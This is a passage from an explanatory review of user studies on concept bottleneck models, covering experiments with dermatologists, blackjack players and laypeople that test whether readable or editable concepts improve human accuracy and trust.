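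Editable concepts did raise people's median confidence in their own answers about sparrows, from 3 without support to 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. Confidence in answers about emails barely differed between groups.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Experts might use concepts differently. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to classify ten images as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. All 12 could see and edit a CBM's concepts, and half also saw saliency maps. The model was 88.5% accurate on its test data but only 70% on these ten images.

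The participants were right 78.3% of the time. Their accuracy was almost the same whether they edited concepts (78.6%) or not (78.0%). Those with saliency maps did better than those without (81.7% against 75.0%), but with six people in each group this could easily be chance. Nobody worked without the model or with its label alone, so the study can't show how the CBM affected these professionals' accuracy.

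Furby and colleagues argue that editing concepts helped participants trust the model appropriately. On images where they edited nothing, participants agreed with the model's label 81.8% of the time, more than the 70% its accuracy justified. On images where they edited something, they agreed with its original label 65.6% of the time, which is closer to 70%. But a doctor who already disagrees with a label has more reason to edit concepts, so the disagreement may have caused the edits.

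In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from one of two CBMs, which were 98.9% and 81.3% accurate at recommending the best move. With the better model, players who saw only its advice chose the best move 84.6% of the time, and those who also saw its concepts did so 91.0% of the time. With the weaker model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The overall benefit of concepts was significant (p = 0.042), but each group had only 13 players and the researchers ran many tests. Letting players edit the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further.

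Like the people who priced apartments, these players would often have done better by copying the model. Even the group with 91.0% accuracy fell well short of the 98.9% accuracy of the model's advice.

In the two studies, people's edits mostly made the concept scores more accurate but usually didn't improve the model's own labels, except with the weaker blackjack model. This may be because a label predictor can use a concept differently from how a person does, and because leakage can make a true correction misleading.

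### Which benefits the experiments support

In two large experiments, laypeople could predict the output of a linear model with two visible coefficients. This is the clearest benefit of readable models, but it doesn't extend to models with eight coefficients. Concept lists gave people little advantage over example images.

Evidence on whether readable models help people catch errors is mixed. Seeing a model's coefficients made laypeople worse at correcting an inflated apartment price unless the procedure drew their attention to the apartment. Seeing concepts helped people resist wrong labels on emails but had no significant effect on whether they resisted wrong labels on sparrows.

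Models often improved laypeople's decisions compared with no model, except on unusual cases such as the apartments with too many bathrooms. There is much less evidence that being able to read the model improved decisions further. The blackjack study found a gain from concepts in small groups, and the sparrow study found one only among people who chose to edit. Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help most when people are unsure of the answer and the concepts are easy to identify. That is plausible, but their two tasks differed in both respects, and one used text while the other used photographs, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

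These experiments don't settle whether readable models improve professionals' decisions. A useful trial would randomly assign far more than 12 dermatologists to work alone, with the model's label, or with its concepts, on images that include the usual share of model errors.
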